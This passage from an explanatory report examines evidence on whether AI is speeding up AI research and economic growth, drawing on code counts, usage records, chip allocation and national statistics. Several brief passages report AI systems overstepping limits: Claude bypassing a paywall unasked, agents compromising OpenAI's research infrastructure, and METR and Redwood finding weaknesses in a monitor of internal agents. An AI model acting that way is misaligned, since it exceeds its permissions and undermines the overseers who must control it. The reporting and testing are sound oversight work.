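So the result depends much more on whether the lines of code are comparable. In METR's first trial, developers who did some tasks with AI and some without wrote about 1.8 times as much code with it, although the estimate is very rough. Dividing eight by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which gives an uplift of about 2.1. If half of the remaining code had little value, the uplift would fall to about 1.5.

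People at METR generate a lot of code that they would never have written by hand. Some of Anthropic's extra code goes into products such as Claude Code, which bring in customers but may do little for research. Kwa's model also assumes that people divide their time to produce the most research, but some may be writing more code because it has become more fun.

However, longer code can't explain the whole increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Kwa doubts that newer models became wordy enough to account for the later rise. His central estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5, though a colleague thought he was relying too heavily on a single measure.

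By Greenblatt's formula, if the number of chips stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If software normally contributes half of AI progress, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code can therefore come with quite a small acceleration in AI progress.

### What companies could publish

Code counts and staff polls are popular partly because companies already have them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes more informative metrics, meant to show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee the research as it gets faster. The metrics include the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing power instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert the controls on them.

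A rising capital share of research spending would suggest that machines were replacing people, but it would also rise if a company ran bigger experiments. OpenAI now publishes how much AI its researchers use, measured in dollars. That figure excludes the costs of experiments and researchers, which are also needed to calculate the share.

Records of how researchers spend their time would help with Kwa's problem. Kwa's model gives almost the same uplift to a researcher who now spends 17% of the day coding as to one who spends 83%. But faster coding would help the first researcher very little, because something other than coding is the bottleneck. Anthropic's public code figures don't show which of the two its researchers more closely resemble.

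Companies disclose some cases of AI getting round controls. Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts during an internal statistics project, without anyone asking it to. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use. Individual cases don't show how often controls fail, which matters because ten incidents in a thousand agent runs would be alarming, but ten in a billion might mean that the controls were working well.

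The balance between capabilities and safety is the hardest of these to see from outside. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

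## Records of where AI is used and where computing power goes

AI companies publish much more about how customers use their models than about how they divide their chips among different uses. Usage records show which kinds of work people already hand over to AI and how far AI use has spread beyond programmers, but they aren't enough to determine how fast AI research is moving.

### What people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do

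The most detailed public record is Anthropic's Economic Index. Anthropic samples conversations with its models and has Claude answer set questions about each anonymised transcript, such as which occupation usually does the task. Anthropic's researchers see only the totals of these answers.

Anthropic (2026) sampled one week in February for the March edition. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs, mostly coding, made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website. By purpose, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work. The work share was the same in November 2025, when there was less personal use and more coursework.

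Coding's share has hardly moved since the September 2025 edition, in which Anthropic put it at 36%. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that in August 2025 education had a share of more than 12%, science more than 7%, and management and business and finance 3% each. People used Claude.ai more than twice as much for science as for business and finance, though far more people work in offices than in laboratories. The share for business and finance had fallen from 6% at the start of the year, but total use grew so quickly that people may still have been using Claude.ai more for this work.

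For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. About a third mainly produced written documents, about a third conversational answers such as explanations, and about a sixth code and other technical work. Coding's share was about twice as large in February, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The June figures go by a conversation's main output instead of the occupation behind it, and they cover only ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Many programmers now use Claude Code, a separate product, and Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it.

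Conversation counts also don't show how much computing power each conversation takes. Among work conversations in the June sample, those that built an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, so building an app took more than 15 times as many tokens as explaining something. Coding and explanations each account for about a sixth of conversations, but coding probably takes many times as much computing power.

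People use ChatGPT quite differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) studied messages from consumer accounts and found that by the middle of 2025, about 73% had nothing to do with work and only about 4% were about programming. The study left out business accounts and is more than a year old, so it probably understates how much people now use ChatGPT for work. Still, the gap between 4% and 35% for programming is a good reason not to treat either company's customers as typical.

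Few of these records separate research from other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes one that does, a study published in November that covered 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 34% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48% of their Claude Code sessions, although Anthropic estimated that it takes only 28% of their time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. So researchers mostly give AI the part of their work that a computer can do and check, which fits the evidence from task tests that AI is weaker at choosing what to study.

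### What the samples miss

The Economic Index covers only Anthropic's customers, and its figures for the API (the interface through which other firms' software calls the model) leave out customers who reach Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon. Claude infers an occupation from the task, so a nurse who asks for help with a tax return adds to the accountants' total. The June sample ran through the American tax deadline, when tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

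Anthropic has also started surveying users, and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. It invited users at random, but the respondents differ greatly from workers as a whole. About 30% have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year. Software engineers and construction managers expected about the same amount of progress in their own jobs, though from different starting points. If the respondents are right, the gap between how much AI can do in AI research and in ordinary work won't widen much over the next year. However, they have no special knowledge of what AI companies are building.

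Outsiders have few ways to check how AI is used. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says outside researchers must choose between the companies' own analyses, which often address questions the companies chose, and public datasets, which contain too much casual use. In a pilot this year, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use, but it still collected the data.

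### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys firms directly, so its data aren't limited to one company's customers. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million firms with employees and contacts part of it every two weeks. The share of firms that said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% by August 2025.

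The bureau later broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording. A restaurant that used a chatbot to write a job advert could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

This survey has a much better sample than the Economic Index, but its measure of AI use is much cruder. A firm where one person drafts one email with AI counts the same as a firm where agents do half the work. A plumbing business with five employees also counts as much as a bank with 50,000. Managers don't always know what their staff use. The survey is good evidence that most American firms were not using AI regularly in 2025, but it can't show how much of the country's work AI was doing.

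### How use spreads inside an AI company

Departments within an AI company allow a cleaner comparison between research and office work, because their staff share an employer and tools. In its study of how agents are changing work, OpenAI measured how much staff use of its coding agent, Codex, grew between November 2025 and June 2026. The last column converts each increase into a doubling time.

| Department | Increase in median use | Doubling time |
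|---|---|---|
| Research | 56 times | 1.2 months |
| Customer support | 32 times | 1.4 months |
| Engineering | 27 times | 1.5 months |
| Legal | 13 times | 1.9 months |

Research grew fastest, as Davidson and Paleka would expect. But customer support outpaced engineering, and OpenAI's average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex instead of a chatbot. Legal, finance and recruiting switched to using mostly Codex around April 2026, later than the technical teams, but then changed over much faster. Inside OpenAI, office work lagged research by months.

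Anthropic's staff show a similar pattern. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour a person worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The ratio in OpenAI's research organisation was 3.1 to 1 in the same month. The companies may count agent time differently, so these ratios don't show that Anthropic was six times as far along.

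### How AI companies divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, including training, and about $2 billion to serving customers. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments, unreleased models and other research, and only a small part paid for the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

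Customers' share of computing power, a little under 30%, is close to the 33% that Dean assumed for the leading company in 2024 and about half the 60% that Inference Magazine guessed. But Dean assigned 4% to experiments and 40% to training runs. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate unless most of what he calls training produced models that nobody outside the company used. Epoch's estimate supports the view that experiments use a great many chips, and so that chips could become a bottleneck for automated research.

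Anthropic's filings show that its spending is growing fast. *Fortune* reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A company in that position has a strong reason to sell as much as it can to customers, even if its researchers want the chips for other work.

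OpenAI has published one direct record of chips moving from one use to another. On August 7, 2026, it found early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted Astra to more secure research systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, Astra-class models used 59.2% fewer chips for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) the following week, while other models used 17.2% more. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. If A is what Astra-class models had been using and O is what the others had been using, then

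0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes O about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and total use fell by only about 2%.

When OpenAI couldn't use the chips for its best model, it used them for research on other models. Tadepalli suggests that a government could slow AI progress by limiting computing power for research. Similarly, a limit on one dangerous model would mostly move research to other work, though perhaps less productive work. The limit would have to cover all research to slow it as a whole.

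### How internal use compares with sales

In November, OpenAI reported that its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, more than almost any office worker earns. This fits the argument that AI too expensive for most jobs can still be worth using in research, although one researcher's total covers many agents running at once.

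The heaviest users spend far more, up to $23,000 a day according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The median was just over $600 in mid-August, and use is doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's Emberson in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Comparing these amounts with what customers buy would be useful. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it has more than 3,500 employees, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. A rough estimate can combine these figures with OpenAI's spending per researcher, assuming Anthropic's staff use AI about as heavily as OpenAI's researchers.

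Average use matters here, and it is higher than the median because a few people use so much. If $23,000 marks the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers and spending follows a lognormal curve, a common shape for lopsided data, the average is about $11,000. If $23,000 is closer to the maximum, the average is lower. The table shows a quarter's internal use, assuming 65 working days, and its size relative to $17 billion of sales.

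| Average use per person per day | 1,000 heavy users | All 3,500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $156 million (0.9%) | $546 million (3.2%) |
| $11,000 | $715 million (4.2%) | $2.5 billion (14.7%) |

The bottom right figure is almost certainly too high, because Anthropic's lawyers and salespeople don't use AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers. The table also compares autumn use with summer sales. Using August's median would make the top row a quarter as large. Customers were therefore buying perhaps 10 to 100 times as much AI work as Anthropic's own staff used. This fits Erdil and Barnett's expectation that most AI copies will do ordinary work.

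But those sums leave out the chips for experiments that agents start, which may cost much more than running the agents. The ratio is also changing quickly, so one quarter's figure is a poor guide to the next. Use that doubles every month grows eightfold in a quarter, while Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the latest quarter. At those rates, internal use worth 3.2% of sales would reach 17% after one quarter and 95% after two. That can't go on for long, because the supply of chips grows far more slowly.

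### Who gets the strongest models first

AI companies' own staff nearly always get the strongest models first. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to anyone else, it asked 18 of its researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one thought it already could, and that four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Mink suggests in the newsletter The Rundown AI that early access gives AI companies time to work out how to use a model for research, and that their large budgets let them do so at scale.

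The head start has been fairly short, though. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, a delay of about two months means the public's models have a time horizon about two-thirds as long as the best internal models.

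Project Glasswing doesn't fit either side's prediction neatly. Finding and fixing software flaws is ordinary paid work, but Anthropic chose the organisations to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had an equally good model, not because they would pay the most. Anthropic also didn't keep the model entirely for its own research, the way the fictional OpenBrain does with its best models in *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them. Anthropic therefore had a sound reason for the restriction, though the benefit to defenders is less certain.

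Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to keep the release small. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, and a general release might have needed more chips than the company had. It would be hard for outsiders to tell whether a release was limited for safety or because chips were scarce.

The same arrangement is now routine. In November Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Access now depends partly on how dangerous a use is, a factor mostly missing from the economic arguments about research and ordinary work.

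Safety restrictions can delay a company's own research too. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Researchers were the first to use these models, and so the first to encounter their dangers. Regulation that applied only to released products would not have covered this incident.

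### Does organisational change set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They take seriously the possibility that AI might automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

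Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, says that a new technology goes through four stages. In AI's case, models improve, companies build products such as coding agents around them, people start using the products, and finally organisations change how they work to take full advantage of them. The last stage is the slowest, and he thinks it takes decades.

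His main example is the electric factory. Factories used to run on one huge steam engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about 40 years later, once factories had given up the central engine and arranged their machines along an assembly line. That took new buildings, new ways of hiring and training people, and new labour laws. He expects firms that treat AI as a drop-in replacement for a worker to be similarly disappointed.

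Narayanan also thinks slow adopters may know something AI companies don't. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most benchmarks would give the same score to an agent that always succeeds at 70% of its tasks and one that fails at random on 30% of attempts at any task. A firm could safely automate the tasks the first agent always completes, but someone would have to check everything the second one does.

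Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of software engineers' work. If so, even a perfectly reliable coding agent would make them only about 1.5 times as productive.

At first sight, this fits the growth in revenue badly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and eightfold a year in early 2026. He asked whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, or slow towards OpenAI's three- or fourfold. The latest quarter's growth works out at about 4.7-fold a year, which looks closer to the second possibility.

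But quick sales are consistent with the argument, because they belong to the third stage, when people start using the products. A law firm can buy AI for every lawyer in a week without changing how it bills clients or trains and promotes staff. Revenue growth would be evidence against Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument only if it continued at this pace until AI was doing a large share of the economy's work. If Anthropic's sales kept growing 4.7-fold a year, in a little over three years they would pass $10 trillion a year, the value of work that marks the start of takeoff in Davidson's definition. If organisational change takes decades, growth will have to slow sharply long before then.

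Anthropic's study of its own staff is a better test because it covers how the work is organised. Some of it supports Narayanan. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Even for nontechnical staff, reading everything their agents write would take about half the working week. Better models wouldn't remove that bottleneck unless people came to trust them enough to stop reading.

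The rest of the study suggests that decades may be too long. Between early 2025 and autumn 2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Staff who had been there for at least a year became 50% more likely to change departments in any given month. A team that wrote short text for the website handed that work to Claude in the spring and moved on to writing prompts and tests for it. Narayanan says this kind of reorganisation has hardly begun, but at Anthropic it happened in under two years.

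Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the tools, hires people who like them, and has few old systems to replace. Narayanan is probably right about hospitals, banks and government offices, which have to satisfy regulators and keep their existing services running while they change. His argument is weaker where a new firm can take customers from an old one, since the new firm doesn't have to reorganise. It is weakest for AI research, and he says himself that his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI, breaks the usual pattern.

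### What the records imply for deployment breadth

One way to date the start of takeoff is by the share of work AI does, but the available records give very different impressions of that share.

| Measure | Figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least a quarter of their tasks seen on Claude, February 2026 | 49% | A task counts even if people rarely use Claude for it |
| US firms that use AI in any business function, late 2025 | About 17% | A single use counts |
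| Anthropic's yearly sales compared with the world's pay for labour | 0.14% | AI work is cheap, and other companies sell it too |

The last figure takes Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $68 billion a year and uses Davidson's estimate that about half of the world's $100 trillion output pays for labour. It would rise to 1.4% if AI did the work for a tenth of what people charge. In Todd's example, a coding task that would take a person an hour costs $30 without AI and 30 cents with it. At that discount, the figure would be 14%. But much of what customers buy is personal use, failed attempts, or work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so the true figure is probably much lower than 14%.

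The records are more informative about which industries AI has reached. Anthropic compared what people do with Claude with an earlier rating of what language models could do in theory, which was 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics and 90% in office administration. Actual use was well below what was possible. Although the two fields have similar potential, coding accounts for far more of Claude's use. The test suggested earlier requires AI to do 10% of the work in most industries. Software may well have reached that threshold, but there is no good evidence that most other industries have.

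Uncertainty about AI's share of the world's work matters less the faster that share is growing. Suppose the share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If it grows 4.7-fold a year, as Anthropic's sales recently did, that tenfold uncertainty shifts the estimated date of takeoff by about 18 months. If it grows by half each year, the shift is nearly six years. A survey that picked tasks at random from real jobs and asked who or what did them last week would narrow the range far more than another count of firms or conversations.

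## What national economic statistics show

The national accounts, in which governments measure output, investment and income, are the longest records that might show AI's effect on the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, worked out what an AI takeoff would look like in them. He describes a singularity in which progress in computing and AI crosses some boundary, after which economic growth keeps accelerating as improvements spread.

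### Why cheap computing isn't enough

The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet American growth never took off. Nordhaus explains in his 2017 draft of the article that an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and that electronic output cannot replace food. The effect of cheaper computing on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace those other inputs.

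In his model, output comes from labour and information capital, such as computers and software. It grows at the rate

g(Y) = α·[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)·g(L)

where g means "growth rate of", A is the productivity of the capital, K is the amount of it, L is labour and α is capital's weight in production. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, α climbs towards 1 as the machines improve, and output becomes roughly

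Y = c·A·K

where c is a constant. Machines then produce output, part of the output becomes more machines, and each generation is better than the last, so growth has no ceiling. If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero, and growth slows to that of the labour force however good the machines get.

Even in the favourable case, explosive growth can take a long time to arrive. It took about 70 years in a simulation Nordhaus ran with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and technology that improves by 10% a year. By year 80, wages were rising 200% a year, although workers' share of income was shrinking towards zero.

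He also checked whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on whatever gets cheaper fastest, which would raise growth without a singularity. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they did slightly the opposite, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The six tests

Nordhaus turned the model into tests that anyone can repeat with newer data. The results here are from the 2017 draft, which used American figures up to about 2015.

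The most basic test is whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Past estimates cluster around 1 and are too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below it, so Nordhaus called the result ambiguous. Even a figure below 1 might not rule out a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which more machines produce more data, and more data makes machines better at each task. In this model, growth can become unbounded even if capital and labour are poor substitutes at first.

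Productivity growth should also rise, which is the model's main prediction. Nordhaus found that growth in total factor productivity had peaked in the 1950s and was only 1.0% a year between 2000 and 2014, so this test was negative. He cautioned that a positive result would be hard to interpret, because productivity growth can rise for many other reasons.

If machines do more of the work, their owners should get more of the income. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, so this test was weakly positive. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital's share passes 80%. At the pace he measured, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years.

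He expected the ratio of capital to output to rise at an accelerating rate, because information capital would accumulate so quickly. The ratio had instead been falling slowly since 1960. He also expected information capital to make up a growing share of the capital stock, and it did, mostly because of software and other intellectual property. But the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen, and on past trends information capital wouldn't dominate for more than a century.

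The last test is for growth that official statistics miss. If computers were improving much faster than statisticians realised, firms that bought them would seem to get more output from the same inputs, so measured productivity would jump in industries outside information technology. Nordhaus found no broad jump.

Of the six tests, two were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. He concluded in the draft, and again in 2021, that the singularity was not near. The tests support that conclusion for their time, but the dates a century away deserve little weight because a straight-line projection can't allow for the acceleration that the tests are meant to detect.

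### What Stanford kept, dropped and added

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched *The Takeoff Tracker* on June 10, 2026, to follow indicators like these monthly. It keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock.

Stanford dropped the elasticity test because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It also dropped the test for hidden productivity because regular data on growth missing from the accounts is, by definition, hard to find. It hopes to add a measure of hidden productivity later.

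It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could rise and then fall. It would rise if companies installed many chips before those chips raised output much, and fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more. Nordhaus's formula supports this point. When Y equals c·A·K, the ratio K/Y equals 1/(c·A), which falls as technology improves. Correcting K for quality, as he wanted, would make the ratio rise and then level off. With or without this correction, a falling ratio may or may not be a sign of takeoff.

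Stanford added growth in output, output per hour, energy use and electricity generation, as well as real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Firms will also pay more to borrow if the machines they buy bring in more money. Rates could therefore rise years before output does, though they also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

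The least familiar addition is the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the share of a product's price that goes to capital anywhere in its supply chain. Suppose a hypothetical server sells for $10,000. Its maker spends $1,000 on wages and $7,000 on parts, and the remaining $2,000 goes to the maker's own capital. If 60% of the parts spending eventually goes to capital, then capital gets $2,000 plus $4,200, or 62% of the price. If the share were 100%, nobody in the supply chain, from the mine to final assembly, would earn a wage. Machines would be making machines by themselves, much as in Cotra's self-sufficient AI population.

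### How the grading works

Stanford compares each indicator with its own history before 2020:

1. It arranges the indicator so that a rise points towards takeoff. It converts a share s into ln(s / (1 − s)), because a share can't go above 100% and the later steps assume there is no limit.
2. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It also estimates how far the indicator tends to wander from the line and how long it stays away.
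3. It simulates many imaginary histories with the same trend and the same kind of wandering, then fits a new line to each one. The differences between these lines show how uncertain the original line is.
4. For each new line, it simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level, apart from the usual wandering.
5. It compares the indicator's latest one-year average with all these simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile, higher than about 95% of them, is strong evidence of takeoff. From the 80th percentile up to the 95th is mild evidence, the 20th or below is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

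The choice of 2010 in step 4 has a large effect on the grades. If a share normally varies by a point or two but has risen by half a point every year since 1997, it will be eight points above its 2010 level by 2026. Stanford would grade that as strong evidence even though the trend hasn't changed. Stanford deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence, which is defensible because capital's share has to climb for decades in Nordhaus's simulation. But this means a strong grade doesn't show that anything changed when modern AI arrived.

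These were the grades in June 2026:

| Indicator | Grade | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Output per hour, growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Real interest rate, 10-year | Neutral | High, but not clearly outside its usual range |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
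| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its peak earlier this century |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to the levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
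| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Energy use, growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Electricity generation, growth | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

Both strong grades went to old trends that have continued. The mild grades are more suggestive of an effect from AI, because a boom in data centres would raise spending on computers and demand for electricity. But such a boom would be evidence of what companies expect AI to do, and all the direct measures of growth and productivity were neutral.

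Some of the positive grades could also be luck. If nothing had changed, each indicator would have a one-in-five chance of a mild or strong grade, and the chance of five or more such grades among 12 independent indicators would be 7%. The real chance is probably higher, because three of the indicators are slightly different measures of information capital and are likely to move together.

### The newest American figures

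Growth has picked up since Stanford issued those grades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, covers American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter. In the table, "annual rate" means how much a figure would change in a year at the quarter's pace.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Annual rate for the quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
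| Output | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Output per hour | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Pay per hour, after inflation | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The rise in output per hour was the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, but the yearly figure implies that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% over the three quarters before. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown 2.3% a year, which is clearly faster than the 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

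Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reported that pay has lagged behind productivity. Workers received 52.7% of the value of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% went to capital and other income. At the pace Nordhaus used, this remaining share would reach 80% in about 70 years, which barely changes his projected date of around 2100.

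### What else could explain the figures

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in growth probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They also found that AI's effects on jobs were small and mixed, and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They did most of this work in June, before the strong third quarter, so AI may have contributed more since.

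AI can also raise output before it does any useful work. A company's spending on data centre construction counts as output straight away, even if nobody uses the chips inside. (Spending on imported chips doesn't add to domestic output.) Carollo and colleagues found that this kind of investment had climbed sharply. A growth surge could therefore come from investors' enthusiasm for AI and end when that enthusiasm fades.

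The fall in workers' share of income also has many possible causes. It began long before generative AI, and Nordhaus noted that economists didn't understand it well and suspected that part of it was a measurement problem. A simpler explanation for the third quarter is that employers usually adjust pay slowly, so profits tend to rise first when output per hour jumps. For companies outside finance, profit per unit of output rose 18.7% over the year.

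Those companies also provide the best evidence that AI may already be having an effect. Their output per hour rose 5.0% over the year, about twice as fast as in business as a whole, while output per hour in manufacturing fell 0.1%. We would expect this difference if AI helped office work first, but showing that AI was responsible would require comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't.

### How long half a point of growth would take to notice

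Suppose AI research doubles in speed, and AI then permanently raises average yearly economic growth from 2% to 2.5%. How many years of data would a statistician need to detect the increase in growth?

That depends on how much growth varies for other reasons. Assume that the standard deviation, the typical distance of a year's growth from its average, is 1.5 points, and that one year's luck doesn't affect the next. Averaging n years of data reduces this noise to 1.5/√n. To reach the 95th percentile, the cut-off Stanford uses for strong evidence, the extra growth has to be 1.645 times the noise. This happens when

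n = (1.645 × 1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 24

So the average needs 24 years for an even chance of crossing the line, and 56 years for an 80% chance. The table shows how these times change with the noise and the cut-off.

| Standard deviation of yearly growth | Years to reach the 80th percentile | Years to reach the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 11 |
| 1.5 points | 6 | 24 |
| 2 points | 11 | 43 |

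In those 24 years, AI research would have made 48 years of progress at its old pace.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes the statistician knows exactly how fast the economy grew on average before AI. An average over the 23 years from 1997 to 2019 has an error of about 0.3 points. With a baseline that uncertain, even unlimited new data would on average fall just short of the 95th percentile.

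Revisions add to the problem. In November the bureau reported that nonfarm business productivity was up 2.1%, and a few weeks later it raised that yearly figure to 2.4%. This revision of 0.3 percentage points was more than half the size of the effect in the example.

Stanford's method would probably miss the change too, because it grades only the latest year. Assuming the same noise and ignoring the method's other adjustments, output growth would have a 31% chance of a mild or strong grade at any one time if AI added half a point, compared with 20% if AI added nothing.

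A growing effect would be easier to detect. If AI added half a point in the first year, a full point in the second and so on, the total would reach the 95th percentile after about four years, when AI would be adding two points a year. Research would still have made eight years of progress before anyone had good statistical evidence from growth figures.

The gains would also be easier to detect if they were concentrated. Suppose the whole half point came from an industry that makes up a tenth of the economy. That industry would grow five points faster, and about a year of data would be enough to detect the change, even if the industry's yearly growth had a standard deviation of 3 points. It therefore makes sense to look for an early warning in official statistics on software and other industries that use a lot of AI before looking at national totals.

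### What ordinary growth rules out

US output isn't growing explosively, so takeoff hasn't begun there if it is dated by output. Output grew 2.6% over the past year, whereas even Christiano's slow takeoff requires about 19% a year for four years. With the noise assumed above, if AI were already adding five percentage points to yearly growth, a single year's figure would have a 95% chance of reaching the 95th percentile, unless something else were slowing the economy by a similar amount.

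Economic growth is still ordinary, which also gives some reason to doubt that a surge is close. An early objection to Davidson's work was that if AI were going to cause explosive growth this century, at least some industries should already be growing very fast. According to the summary *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, he found this plausible but thought it mainly counted against such growth before 2050. The objection is weaker now that the leading AI companies' revenue is multiplying every year, though they are still a tiny part of the economy.

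The national figures are much less informative about a takeoff defined by the speed of AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but national output would look the same if that estimate were wrong. Anthropic's sales amount to less than 0.1% of the world economy, and better models add to growth only when customers do more with them. A year of normal statistics also doesn't weaken Kokotajlo's objection that danger could come before growth.

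Growth might stay fairly ordinary even after AI has taken over a great deal of work. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future AI* that weak links limit the growth explosion, because the tasks nobody has automated hold back the rest, as they do in Davidson's model.

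## Forecasts and expert surveys

Growth statistics can confirm a takeoff only after it has begun, so estimating its start date in advance requires a forecast. The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published updates in April, August and November 2026.

### How the AI Futures Model turns evidence into dates

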